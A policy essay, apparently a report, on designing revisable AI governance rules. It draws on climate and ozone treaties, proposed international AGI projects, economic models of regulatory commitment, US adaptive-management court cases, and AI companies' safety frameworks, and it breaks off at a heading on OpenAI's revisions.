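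The UN Environment Programme reached a similar conclusion in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025*. It projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries fully carried out their pledges, compared with 2.6 to 2.8°C in the previous year's report. But about 0.1°C of that improvement came from changes in method, and the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel roughly another 0.1°C. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

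The record looks better over a longer period, since projections made around the time of the Paris summit were for 3 to 3.5°C of warming. Cheaper solar power and batteries explain some of the fall, and nobody can say exactly how much the agreement contributed. Paris shows that a fixed schedule can keep nearly every country returning to an issue, but also that countries can follow the schedule and leave most of the problem unsolved.

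### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

The members of Intelsat and the Montreal Protocol had stronger reasons to stay in and comply than the parties to Paris:

| Condition | Satellites | Ozone | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | The United States had a large technical lead | A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs | Few companies make the best chips or models, but anyone can copy published weights |
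| Substitutes | Undersea cables could carry some of the traffic | Industry found replacements for most uses | Narrow systems can do some jobs, but not all those of the most capable models |
| Trade measures | Members got service, contracts and technical data | Parties stopped trading the chemicals with outsiders | Governments already restrict exports of AI chips |
| A dominant state | The United States, with a lead that others expected to shrink | The United States was a major producer and came to support strict limits | The United States leads, but China is a serious rival |

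The ozone treaty's trade measures were unusually well designed because they gave states a reason to accept later amendments as well as to join. Parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. The London Amendment extended the bans to its newly listed chemicals, and it treated any state that had not accepted the limits on a chemical as a non-party for that chemical. A government could still refuse an amendment, but it might then lose suppliers and customers. Developing countries that joined also got ten extra years to comply and a fund to cover the agreed additional costs.

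AI chips offer a similar way to apply pressure. Making the most advanced ones requires machines from ASML in the Netherlands and, for now, factories owned by TSMC in Taiwan. A group of countries that controlled those supplies could refuse to sell to anyone who rejected a new limit. But companies adapt quickly to such restrictions, as Nvidia did by redesigning its chips, and the pressure weakens as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

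The lack of substitutes is a bigger problem. People who gave up CFCs kept their refrigerators, and the companies that made CFCs could sell the replacements. A state that gave up the most capable AI might lose military and economic power it could not get any other way. Some limits would require less sacrifice. States might fairly easily accept a ban on models that help people build biological weapons, because most users would lose nothing.

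Cheating on an AI agreement would also be easier to hide than cheating on the ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere found that emissions of a banned CFC were rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. Air samples can't reveal a secret training run, so inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for.

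The Montreal Protocol also gave its members shared evidence through regular reports from expert panels. The United Nations has started building something similar for AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The founding resolution scheduled the first two Dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

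The panel's yearly summary may inform policy but not prescribe it, and its mandate excludes military AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, called the UN's earlier proposal for such a panel a "relatively modest" step and expected that turning it into a strong agency could take years or decades. The panel could still be useful much sooner if governments agree on limits elsewhere and need evidence they all accept, but for now it is not attached to a treaty whose limits its findings could change.

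### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar suggest Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI. They see it as evidence that a dominant country may share control of an important technology, and that a small group of allies can agree quickly if it leaves the permanent terms for later. They do not claim that an international AGI project is desirable, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory.

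MacAskill developed the idea into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). One of its aims is to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban other large training runs unless the project approved them.

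Several parts of the draft could change later. The project could move its compute threshold, initially 10²⁷ operations, as algorithms improved. Members could amend the treaty with two-thirds of the votes. The treaty would be interim, with definitive arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner.

The voting rule for amendments needs more work. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, the other founders 15 percent, and countries in good standing 10 percent. Countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought all of it, the United States would hold 67.5 percent of the voting shares (52 of 77), and could amend the treaty alone if the required majority is counted only among those shares. In MacAskill's summary of the proposal, major decisions also need the approval of two thirds of the founding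 members, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty text omits that condition. A final version should restore it so that the United States, which the amendment rule is meant to restrain, cannot change the rule alone.

The project could also make AI more dangerous in the short run. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would speed up development, but thinks a large lead would let the project slow down at the most dangerous moments. That works only if no rival is close behind, and China, which could join but not as a founder, might prefer to compete. The draft also gives most people little say, which MacAskill calls unjust but perhaps unavoidable.

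MacAskill has since become less sure of the whole idea. The reasons, given in a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, are that rapid self-improvement by AI now seems likely to be milder than MacAskill had thought, and that ordinary commercial incentives seem more likely to make AI systems safe.

### A halt that two governments could revise

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would stop dangerous development before negotiating anything else. Their institute is the one associated with Yudkowsky and Soares, who also want an international halt. Their draft agreement contains these main limits:

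- States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. This is below the level of some existing models, including DeepSeek's R1, which they put at about 4 × 10²⁴.
- Inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.
- Anyone with computing power greater than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.
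- States would restrict research that makes general AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify.

A technical body would test the models the agreement still allowed and propose new limits. If waiting posed a security risk, the body's director could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and each would have a veto. The Council could also amend the treaty itself by consensus. All parties would attend a review conference every three years.

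This could be much faster than any of the older treaties, because only two governments would have to agree. But deadlock would favour the weaker rule. If the director lowered the threshold and one government refused to confirm the change, the old threshold would return after 30 days. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, then after two years a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would achieve what had once taken 9 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the figure for R1. The restrictions on research are meant to prevent such progress, but nobody knows how well they would work. Negotiators could instead let an emergency reduction stand until both governments agreed to lift it. That would be safer, but it would give one official great power, and both governments might refuse to sign.

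The two-member Council also creates a problem of consent, because other states could recommend amendments but not vote on them. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, requires the support of a majority of developing countries if its members vote on an adjustment. A state that disliked a change could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the draft would permit other countries to attack its facilities as a last resort. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to grow and argue that having fewer decision-makers makes the agreement more responsive. States outside the Council might still reasonably think that two rivals had made the agreement at their expense.

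Critics also object to the cost of a halt that could last for decades, and to the surveillance needed to enforce it. Scher and colleagues reply that private development of superintelligence would concentrate power far more than an agreement would, perhaps in the hands of ten people or fewer. They admit that governments do not yet want one, so they suggest starting with hotlines, shared information and advance notice of large training runs.

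Delay would make their draft treaty harder to apply. The draft mostly controls training, but they accept that if AI systems could substantially automate AI research, governments would also need more invasive controls on how people run existing models. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a treaty signed in 2027 might need those controls from the start.

### Would the leading state keep its promise?

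A promise to renegotiate matters most to the weaker parties, and the stronger party may have the least reason to keep it when the time comes. Suppose the leading state would lose 20 units of whatever it values by accepting new terms, and its partners would leave if it refused. It should agree if it would lose 30 from their departure, but if its lead has grown so much that it would lose only 10, it gains by breaking its promise.

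The United States had reason to trade later influence over Intelsat for early control because its lead was expected to shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that if American dominance in AI grew instead, the United States might be less willing to make that trade. MacAskill's draft makes this problem worse by allowing the permanent terms to be delayed until five years after AGI, when the leader may need its partners least.

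Bostrom gives a discouraging precedent. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to cooperate on atomic energy and to continue full cooperation after the war. Once the bomb worked, Congress passed the McMahon Act of 1946, which cut Britain off from technology it had helped develop. A formal treaty would have given only somewhat more protection, because American courts follow a later act of Congress when it conflicts with an earlier treaty.

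Bostrom would therefore rely more on property rights. Private companies would build AGI, and people and governments around the world would buy shares in them. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners, including foreign shareholders, if it takes their property. Influential Americans would own shares too, so they would have a reason to oppose a seizure. This arrangement could also start sooner than a treaty, because the companies already exist.

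However, shares protect a claim to money better than they protect a say in how a government uses AI. The government could restrict what the company sold abroad without taking anyone's shares. Compensation can also come late. The United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877, in breach of a treaty, and the Supreme Court did not uphold compensation for the seizure until 1980.

MacAskill proposes physical safeguards instead. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, all the founders would have access to switches that could shut down its data centres, and the model's weights would be usable only if two thirds of the founders agreed to decrypt them. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the switches, and suggests an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy them. These measures would give countries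 more to lose by breaking a promise, but a state that already had a working copy of the weights and enough chips at home could ignore them.

The timing of the renegotiation may therefore matter more than its wording. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea can use their chip industries as leverage today, but they will lose much of that leverage once the United States has all the chips it needs or can make them itself. If they join a project like MacAskill's, they should insist on holding the first renegotiation before then, and on the right to suspend deliveries if it does not take place.

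## Keeping an adjustable rule binding and specific

A leading state may break its promise to renegotiate a treaty once it no longer needs its partners. Domestic rules have a similar weakness if officials can revise them at any time. A company has no reason to object to a safety rule that doesn't affect its plans, but when the rule is about to block a finished product, the company asks for an exception, and its workers, customers and investors may well support the request. Critics of adjustable rules conclude that officials will relax a rule just when it starts to block what companies want to do, so only companies that had no wish to break the rule will end up following it.

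A vague rule is weaker still. If the law only tells an agency to "adapt to new evidence", the agency can read a report, hold a meeting, change nothing and truthfully claim to have complied. Adaptive management, in which officials treat each policy as an experiment, has drawn this criticism. Houck (2010), in *Nature or Nuture*, reports that the legal scholar Bruce Pardy sees it as "a license to kill", because without legal constraints it becomes whatever anyone wants. Houck contrasts Pardy with another legal scholar, J.B. Ruhl, who thinks that ecosystems are too complex for anyone to write a flawless plan at the start and that existing law hinders managers who try to learn. The two views are compatible, since managers may need room to change their plans and also misuse it.

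In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) want AI rules to be both binding and flexible. Governments would require minimum safety standards based on current knowledge, then improve them as they learn more. Reuel and Undheim admit that this approach risks weak oversight, uncertainty for companies and capture by industry. Even an honest and well-informed regulator has reasons to give way, so better officials alone would not remove these risks.

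### Why a well-meaning regulator gives way

Economists call a policy time-inconsistent if the best plan to announce in advance is no longer the best one to follow once people have acted on it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where nobody should build houses. If people believed that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But they know that protecting the plain will be worth the cost once it has enough houses, so they build them, and army engineers then build the levees.

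Patents show how governments can avoid the problem. Once a product exists, society gains if everyone can copy it freely, so an official who decided case by case would never enforce a patent. Inventors would learn this and stop inventing. Governments therefore fix the length of a patent in advance, weighing the encouragement it gives inventors against the harm of a temporary monopoly.

Kydland and Prescott assume that society agrees on its goals and that officials know what effects their decisions will have. The officials are not short-sighted either. They still get a worse result by choosing the best policy at each moment, and a little mathematics shows why. Suppose people first make a choice x₁. The government then sets a policy π₂, and people respond with a second choice x₂. Society's welfare, S, depends on all three. When officials set π₂, they treat x₁ as fixed because it lies in the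 past. But people made that choice partly by guessing what π₂ would be, so the officials leave out this effect:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The first factor measures how much people's early choice depends on the later policy they expect. The second measures how much that early choice matters to society, both directly and through the later choice. Discretion does no harm if either factor is zero. A regulator can therefore revise a reporting form whenever it likes, because hardly anyone bases a costly decision on a guess about what the form will look like years later. Revising a safety test that freely can do harm, because companies decide how much to spend on safety long before they take the test.

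Kydland and Prescott's main application was inflation. In their model, unemployment falls only when prices rise faster than people expected. A government free to choose its policy at any time tries to create such surprises, but people learn to expect them, and inflation ends up higher without any fall in unemployment. The background paper for their economics prize, Nobel Prize (2004), describes the problem as affecting many policy decisions. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* gives bank regulation as one example. A government may promise never to rescue reckless banks, but if they are about to collapse and take the economy with them, a rescue looks like the lesser evil, and bankers know this when they decide how much risk to take.

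### A safety test that the regulator may waive

Suppose an AI company gains 8 from releasing a model, and can spend 3 on safety work that makes the model pass a required test. The regulator can waive the test. The results for each side are:

| What happens | Company | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| The company does the safety work and releases the model | 8 − 3 = 5 | 12 |
| The company skips the work and the regulator waives the test | 8 | 6 |
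| The company skips the work and the regulator blocks the model | 0 | 4 |

If the company skips the work, the regulator gets 6 by waiving the test and 4 by enforcing it, because enforcement would deprive the public of a useful product. The regulator therefore waives the test. The company foresees this and skips the work, which gets it 8 instead of 5. If the rule were fixed and the regulator couldn't grant a waiver, the company would get 5 by doing the work and nothing by skipping it. It would then do the work, and the regulator would get 12 instead of 6.

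The problem arises only because the regulator prefers an untested release to no release. If it thought the model might cause a catastrophe, and so valued a waiver at less than 4, it would block the model, and the company would know that. Discretion is therefore most dangerous for risks that seem tolerable in any one case or that officials underestimate.

A regulator might also refuse the waiver to protect its reputation. Granting it gains 2 now but loses 6 at the next case if the next company also skips the work. A regulator that weights the next case more than a third as heavily as the present one should therefore refuse. Relying on reputation works less well where only a few companies build the most advanced models, where officials change jobs every few years, and where each company can argue that its case is special.

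The fixed rule also has a weakness, because the test may be wrong. Let e be the chance that it fails a model that is actually safe. Under the fixed rule, a company that does the safety work expects to gain

8(1 − e) − 3

which is positive only if e is below 5/8. The regulator, which gets 4 whenever the test blocks a model, expects 12 − 8e. If the test wrongly fails one safe model in four, that comes to 10. Just below 5/8 it is still about 7, which is better than the 6 it would get by granting waivers. Above 5/8, the company gives up on both the safety work and the release, and the regulator gets only 4. Rigidity beats discretion until the test is so bad that complying with it no longer pays, and then it does worse. That point comes much sooner if the safety work is expensive. If it cost 6 instead of 3, companies would give up once e passed a quarter.

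The legislature could instead let a separate body grant waivers, but only if the company proves that the test has failed a safe model. Suppose the test wrongly fails 70 percent of safe models. The body recognises 80 percent of these errors, so only 14 percent of safe models remain blocked. It also wrongly clears one in ten companies that skipped the safety work. A company that does the work now expects 8 × 0.86 − 3 = 3.88, and one that skips it expects 8 × 0.1 = 0.8. Companies therefore do the work, and the regulator expects 12 × 0.86 + 4 × 0.14 = 10.88. This avoids both the collapse of investment under discretion and the deadlock under the rigid rule.

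The arrangement fails if companies can persuade the body to clear them by mistake. If it cleared half of those that had skipped the work, skipping would be worth 4, more than the 3.88 from doing it. The body should therefore gain nothing from a release, and the company should have to prove its case with evidence about the model itself, because evidence that the test is unreliable could also get an unsafe model through. A test that needs this many exceptions should be replaced, so the body should have to report every error it finds to whoever can change the test.

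### Freedom within a fixed limit

Economists later asked how much freedom to give an official who knows things the lawmaker does not. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) modeled a central bank that has private information about the economy, which is a reason to let it decide, but is also tempted to create surprise inflation. They found that the best arrangement is a cap on inflation, below which the bank chooses freely. The bank should have less freedom when the temptation is stronger or its information is less valuable, and none when the temptation is severe and the information matters little.

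Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) reached a similar result in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, which studies people who want to save but are tempted to spend. They cannot lock all their money away, because they may have a real need for some of it. The best commitment always includes a minimum amount of saving, and under certain conditions they need no other restriction.

In both cases the limit works because lawmakers can predict which way the decision-maker will be tempted to err. The central bank is tempted to allow too much inflation, so the cap rules out only high inflation. A company that wants to release a model usually pushes the regulator towards leniency, so a legislature could set a minimum and let the regulator ask for more. For example, the law might require at least four weeks of outside testing for the largest models and let the regulator extend this to sixteen. The regulator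 could then respond to new evidence without a new law, and no company could bargain the testing period below four weeks. The European Commission is under a similar limit, since it may remove a use from the AI Act's high-risk list only if this does not lower the overall level of protection.

After a disaster, officials may instead be tempted to ban more than the evidence justifies, which is a reason for an upper limit as well. A limit can also be wrong from the start or become outdated, and lawmakers can use the economists' models to choose a limit only if they know how strong the temptation is. Someone must therefore be able to change the limit, but it should be a slower body than the one the limit restrains, because the limit would not restrain a regulator that could change it during a dispute with a company.

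### What American courts did with vague plans

Since the 1990s, American agencies that manage forests, rivers and wildlife have promised adaptive management in almost everything they do, which has tested how open-ended a plan can legally be. Ruhl and Fischman (2010), in *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, call what most of them practise "a/m-lite", a diluted version in which the agency states no hypothesis, tests nothing and promises to respond somehow if problems appear. They found 120 federal court decisions that used the term "adaptive management". In 31 of these, the court considered whether an agency's adaptive management was legal, and the government lost more than half of those cases.

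That is a poor record, because American courts usually defer to agencies. But agencies often lose cases about natural resources. In another study of 729 challenges to the Forest Service, the agency won only 57.6 percent. The government also lost some of the 31 for reasons that had nothing to do with adaptive management. The individual decisions are more informative than the total:

| Plan | What it promised | Result in court |
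|---|---|---|
| Delta smelt, California (2007) | A working group would meet and consider changes if the fish were in danger | Rejected |
| Salmon in the same water system (2008) | Water above 56°F would reopen the federal review, and operators had binding duties | Adaptive plan upheld |
| Campfires in the High Sierra (2007) | The Forest Service would loosen its limits, then monitor and adjust | Rejected |
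| Snowmobiles in Yellowstone (2008) | Managers would adjust, but had no measurable standard for harm to the park | Rejected |
| Wind farm near endangered bats (2009) | The company would consult experts on the "potential for adaptive management" | Construction stopped |
| Gas drilling in Wyoming (2010) | Officials would settle the safeguards later, site by site | Upheld |
| National Elk Refuge, Wyoming (2010) | Managers would move away from winter feeding through an undefined "structured framework" | Upheld |

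The two California fish plans are the best comparison because the same judge, Oliver Wanger, ruled on both under the Endangered Species Act. The act forbids federal agencies to put a listed species at risk of extinction, and Wanger asked whether each plan made it reasonably certain that the agency would comply. The smelt plan had a detailed matrix of risk levels, and a working group had to meet if the fish reached them, but the group only had to consider its options. The salmon plan contained conditions that the operators of the dams and pumps had to meet.

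Wanger also compared the smelt plan with one for building on land near Sacramento. The Sacramento plan was less detailed overall, but it had measurable goals and required specific measures such as buying land for conservation. Wanger therefore cared less about how detailed a plan was than about whether it guaranteed some action.

The elk case shows the limit of this protection. The managers wanted to cut the winter herd from about 13,000 to 11,000 but did not say how, and many local people wanted the feeding to continue. The court still upheld the plan. The Endangered Species Act gave Wanger a firm standard, whereas the law on wildlife refuges leaves managers much more choice. Ruhl and Fischman conclude that judges enforce the standards they find in statutes and regulations but will not force an agency to learn. In one case, judges refused to examine whether the Forest Service had learned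 anything from earlier logging before it started a similar project.

Courts have also held agencies to their own earlier promises. The Northwest Forest Plan of 1994 covers 24.4 million acres and tries to combine logging with protecting the northern spotted owl and hundreds of other species. It required officials to survey a site for some of about 400 species before anyone cut trees there. Judge William Dwyer upheld the plan, but wrote that "monitoring is central to the plan's validity" and that officials would have to reconsider the plan if the monitoring stopped. In 2004 the Bush administration tried to drop the surveys, and in 2005 a court blocked it. The court agreed that the government could change its mind, but only after analysing and publishing the environmental consequences of removing such a basic part of the plan. An appeals court made a similar decision in 2006 about the survey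 for a single species, the red tree vole, which the owls eat.

Agencies that had bound themselves to monitor could adjust with less paperwork than those that had not. When opponents argued that new information about wildlife or water required a completely new environmental study, courts twice replied that the plan already had a procedure for dealing with new information.

Binding commitments were also expensive. The programme spent about $50 million on monitoring in its first ten years, and loggers cut far less timber than planned. When a survey found a sensitive species, managers usually abandoned the timber sale. Jack Ward Thomas, who led the team that designed the plan, later said the surveys had never been part of the team's proposal. A rule that officials cannot quietly ignore may change policy more than expected, so the people who write it need to think harder about what it will require.

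Later reviews found a similar pattern. A legal memorandum from the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF, 2018) reports that courts have tended to uphold plans with specific monitoring methods and thresholds for action. Fischman and Ruhl, in *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, add that judges often explain how to repair a plan as well as what is wrong with it. But they see a mismatch between adaptive management and American administrative law, which expects an agency to consult the public, make one final decision and defend it in court. Ruhl and Fischman compare that system to a switch and adaptive management to a dial. Craig and Ruhl (2014), in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, propose a separate legal track for decisions that agencies expect to keep adjusting. This would help agencies with clear goals, but it would also remove some of the checks that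 exposed the smelt plan's flaws.

### Triggers that someone can enforce

*Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (Nie and Schultz, 2011) suggests using triggers to satisfy both the managers and the courts, and compares them to traffic lights. A red light marks a legal standard that nobody may cross. A yellow light warns of harm early enough for the agency to slow down or add protection, and a green light allows more development.

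Guidance for cattle grazing in national forests shows that a requirement can be fixed while managers choose how to meet it. A plan might bar cattle from certain streams before 15 June. The manager can keep them out with a permanent fence, an electric fence or a different pasture, and can switch between these methods without a new environmental study if the original study covered them all. The plan might also require at least a tenth of the willows along a stream to be young within ten years, so that anyone can check whether the chosen method works.

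A poorly chosen trigger can give the wrong people control over when a rule changes. In Alaska's Tongass National Forest, the Forest Service divided the land into three groups and opened the least sensitive to logging first. If companies cut 100 million board feet of timber in each of two consecutive years, the service could plan logging in the second group, and at 150 million, in the third. It reasoned that companies would reach these levels only if demand was real. But the trigger measures how much companies cut, not how logging affects the forest, so companies can open new land by logging more, which they already want to do. An AI rule that relaxed its limits once enough people used a model would have the same fault.

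Nie and Schultz studied eight plans with triggers and found that most amounted to contingency planning, in which agencies promised to respond to problems but had designed no way to learn what caused them. Schultz and Nie (2012), in *Decision-making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, found that people outside an agency had limited power to enforce the monitoring or the promised response. Agencies can make these promises binding, but they prefer to keep their discretion. In 2005 the Forest Service cited the need to be adaptive when it wrote planning rules that made forest plans "strategic and aspirational" and dropped a standard that protected wildlife populations. A court ruled against the agency in 2007.

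Nie and Schultz therefore recommend that agencies make both the monitoring and the response enforceable, with dates, and that they show the whole plan will meet the legal standards. Agencies should also say at the start who will design, carry out, interpret and pay for the monitoring, publish the reasons for each trigger, and use the results in later decisions.

People still have to agree on where to put the triggers and what to compare the results with. *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (2012) identifies both as sources of conflict. If a river has already lost most of its fish, a plan that measures decline from today's level allows damage that a plan using an older baseline would not. AI rules can have the same problem if they compare each model with the one before it instead of with a fixed baseline. If a regulator allows each model to be up to 20 percent more dangerous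 than its predecessor, then after ten such releases the latest model could be about six times as dangerous as the first without any release breaking the rule.

### Making it unpleasant to leave a rule out of date

Triggers can force an agency to respond, but they help little when several parties must agree on the new rule and one of them prefers the old one. A penalty default gives that party a reason to cooperate. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the idea in a 1989 article on contracts, arguing that courts should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a term the parties would dislike, so that people have a reason to settle the matter themselves. Karkkainen (2003) brought the idea into environmental regulation in *Adaptive Ecosystem Management and Regulatory Penalty Defaults*. The Endangered Species Act contains a strong example. It bars landowners from harming a listed species unless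 they get a permit, which requires an acceptable conservation plan. Landowners negotiate because they may otherwise be unable to build at all.

Suppose an updated AI rule would cost a company 10 a year and the old rule costs it 4. The company saves 6 for every year it can delay the update. If the law replaces the old rule after a deadline with a default that costs 12, delay past the deadline costs the company 2 a year more than the update would, so the company would rather have the update.

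Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin made penalty defaults part of a broader theory, which they call experimentalist governance. In *Learning from Difference* (2008) and later work, they describe a cycle with four parts:

1. A central body and local bodies agree on broad goals and on ways to measure progress.
2. The local bodies choose their own methods.
3. They report their results regularly, and others in the same position review them and compare the alternatives.
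4. Everyone revises the goals, measures and methods in the light of what they have learned.

Where participants would not cooperate willingly, an unattractive default pushes them to take part. The theory answers Pardy's complaint by giving local bodies a great deal of freedom but requiring them to justify how they used it to people who know the work and can see which bodies did better.

De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, count the protection of dolphins in the eastern Pacific as a success. Tuna there often swim beneath dolphins, so fishing crews set their nets around both, and in 1986 they killed more than 130,000 dolphins. American law barred tuna from countries whose fleets killed too many, but the government delayed applying the ban until an environmental group sued and a court ordered it to in 1990. In 1992 the fishing countries agreed on an annual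 limit that would fall from 19,500 deaths in 1993 to below 5,000 by 1999. Each large vessel got a share of the limit and carried an observer. Captains who killed many dolphins could learn from those who killed few, for instance how to lower the edge of a net so the animals could escape. Crews killed about 3,600 dolphins in 1993, far below that year's limit.

The agreement was not the only cause of the fall in dolphin deaths, which had already dropped by about four-fifths between 1986 and 1991, before it existed. Dolphin populations have also recovered more slowly than biologists expected. The import ban was clearly important, but it became effective only after outsiders took the government to court. The Montreal Protocol, which the same article discusses, used trade bans in a similar way.

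Critics doubt that the theory works as widely as its supporters hope. David Super (2008) argues in *Laboratories of Destitution* that it has failed in American antipoverty law because poor people lack the bargaining power and information the theory assumes they have. This matters for AI because people whom an automated system rejects for a job or a loan rarely take part when companies and officials compare results. Tanja Börzel (2012) asks in *Experimentalist Governance in the EU: The Emperor's New Clothes?* whether the theory describes anything new, given how much European cooperation depends on the threat of ordinary law. Sabel and Zeitlin can reply that the threat is part of their design, but that reply concedes that comparison and learning need legal pressure to back them.

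Penalty defaults are also time-inconsistent. The AI Act's original deadline for high-risk systems worked like one, because if technical standards were late, companies would have had to comply without them. The standards were late, and legislators postponed the deadline. Like the regulator in the game, they faced a last-minute choice in which enforcing the rule looked worse than waiving it. A default that would shut down an industry is therefore a weak threat. A default that costs companies somewhat more than the updated rule is much easier to enforce, and it should take effect automatically.

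### Five questions for any clause

The cases suggest five questions to ask about a clause in any adjustable rule:

1. Who must act?
2. By when?
3. On what evidence?
4. What follows if they do not?
5. Who can enforce it?

Acting here means either changing something or publicly deciding not to. The smelt working group had to meet and consider its options, which would not count. The answer to the last question should include someone outside the body that has to act. The import ban on tuna had a clear standard and a serious penalty, but it had little effect until an outside group could make the government apply it. AI companies' own safety frameworks began as promises that no outsider could enforce, but under SB 53 California's attorney general can now seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its framework.

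For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) read 49 documents on AI governance from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. Two texts from North Carolina illustrate the questions above. The state's framework for its own use of AI directs agencies to notify people whom an AI system may affect. Senate Bill 735 would require AI developers to report safety incidents.

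| Question | Notice duty in the state framework | Incident reports under Senate Bill 735 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The agency that uses the system | The developer |
| By when? | The duty has no stated deadline | Within 72 hours |
| On what evidence? | Someone "may be impacted" | A safety incident |
| What follows if they do not? | The duty has no stated consequence | The attorney general can take action |
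| Who can enforce it? | Only officials within the government | The attorney general, but not the public in general |

The notice duty offers limited protection because the framework expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the state. People who apply for public benefits can still appeal under other laws, but someone who never learns that an AI system was involved has little reason to question it. The incident clause answers all five questions, although much would depend on how officials interpret "safety incident". But the clause is not law. The bill was still in committee in September 2026, after almost eighteen months without progress, so only the vaguer notice duty binds agencies, and only weakly. New York's RAISE Act contains a similar 72-hour duty that will apply from January 2027.

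A clause can also appear to have changed when it has not. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish revisions that change what an institution does from those that only restate its commitments. North Carolina's AI roadmap, published in July 2026, gave each of its 25 recommendations an owner and a date but left the general notice duty unchanged. It also recommended ways for people to give feedback and raise concerns, but named no law or budget that would give anyone a right to a correction. One council member told the researchers, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates."

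Federal policy on government AI changed in substance in April 2025, when the replacement for a 2024 memorandum removed agencies' duties to notify people and let them opt out. A real revision can therefore be a loss, so showing that a rule changed doesn't show that it improved. A new duty on paper also doesn't prove that anyone acts differently. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that could verify compliance with fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements. A reviewer should therefore ask what officials or companies did differently after a revision.

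The five questions can also improve a clause that gives officials the right power but no reason to use it. The AI Act lets the Commission change its compute threshold, although Reuel and Undheim criticised the Act in 2024 for having no provision to do so. But the Act sets no deadline for a change, so nobody can easily show that the Commission is late. A stronger clause might require the AI Office to test models on both sides of the threshold each March and publish the results. If a model below the threshold matched those above it, the Commission would have six months to change the threshold or publish its reasons for keeping it. If it did neither, every model with similar results would automatically face the stricter duties until the Commission decided, and any member state could take the Commission to court for failing to act. Companies that disliked the automatic rule would have a reason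 to press for a decision, and the Commission could still decide to keep the old threshold.

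## What AI companies' own adjustable safety rules show

In the two years that the European Commission left its compute threshold unchanged, AI companies rewrote their own safety rules several times. Each leading developer has a safety framework, a document setting out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. These frameworks are the best available record of AI rules that have been revised. Their weakness is that each company writes, interprets and can change the rules it has to follow.

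### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example:

1. OpenAI decides which dangers to track. They are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, a danger must be plausible, measurable and new, and able to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.
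2. It sets two capability thresholds for each danger. A model is "High" if it makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. It is "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert design a new pathogen as deadly as the worst known ones.
3. Staff run automated tests before a release and can add slower studies by experts.
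4. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.
5. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff judges the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.
6. OpenAI publishes test results and its reasons for releasing the model, with some redactions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version, explains how its rules can change. Any team can propose new wording, with the evidence for and against it. The advisory group assesses the proposal, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. The leaders can also act without the advisory group, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

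Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL). An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make a biological weapon. If Anthropic does not have the required protections ready, it must weaken the model or postpone its release. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which is based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes an early test of the policy. In February 2025, safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have reached ASL-3. Rivals were preparing their own releases, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still held the model back for more tests, which found it less dangerous than the staff had feared. The rule worked in this case, but the delay lasted less than a week.

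### How OpenAI rewrote its limits

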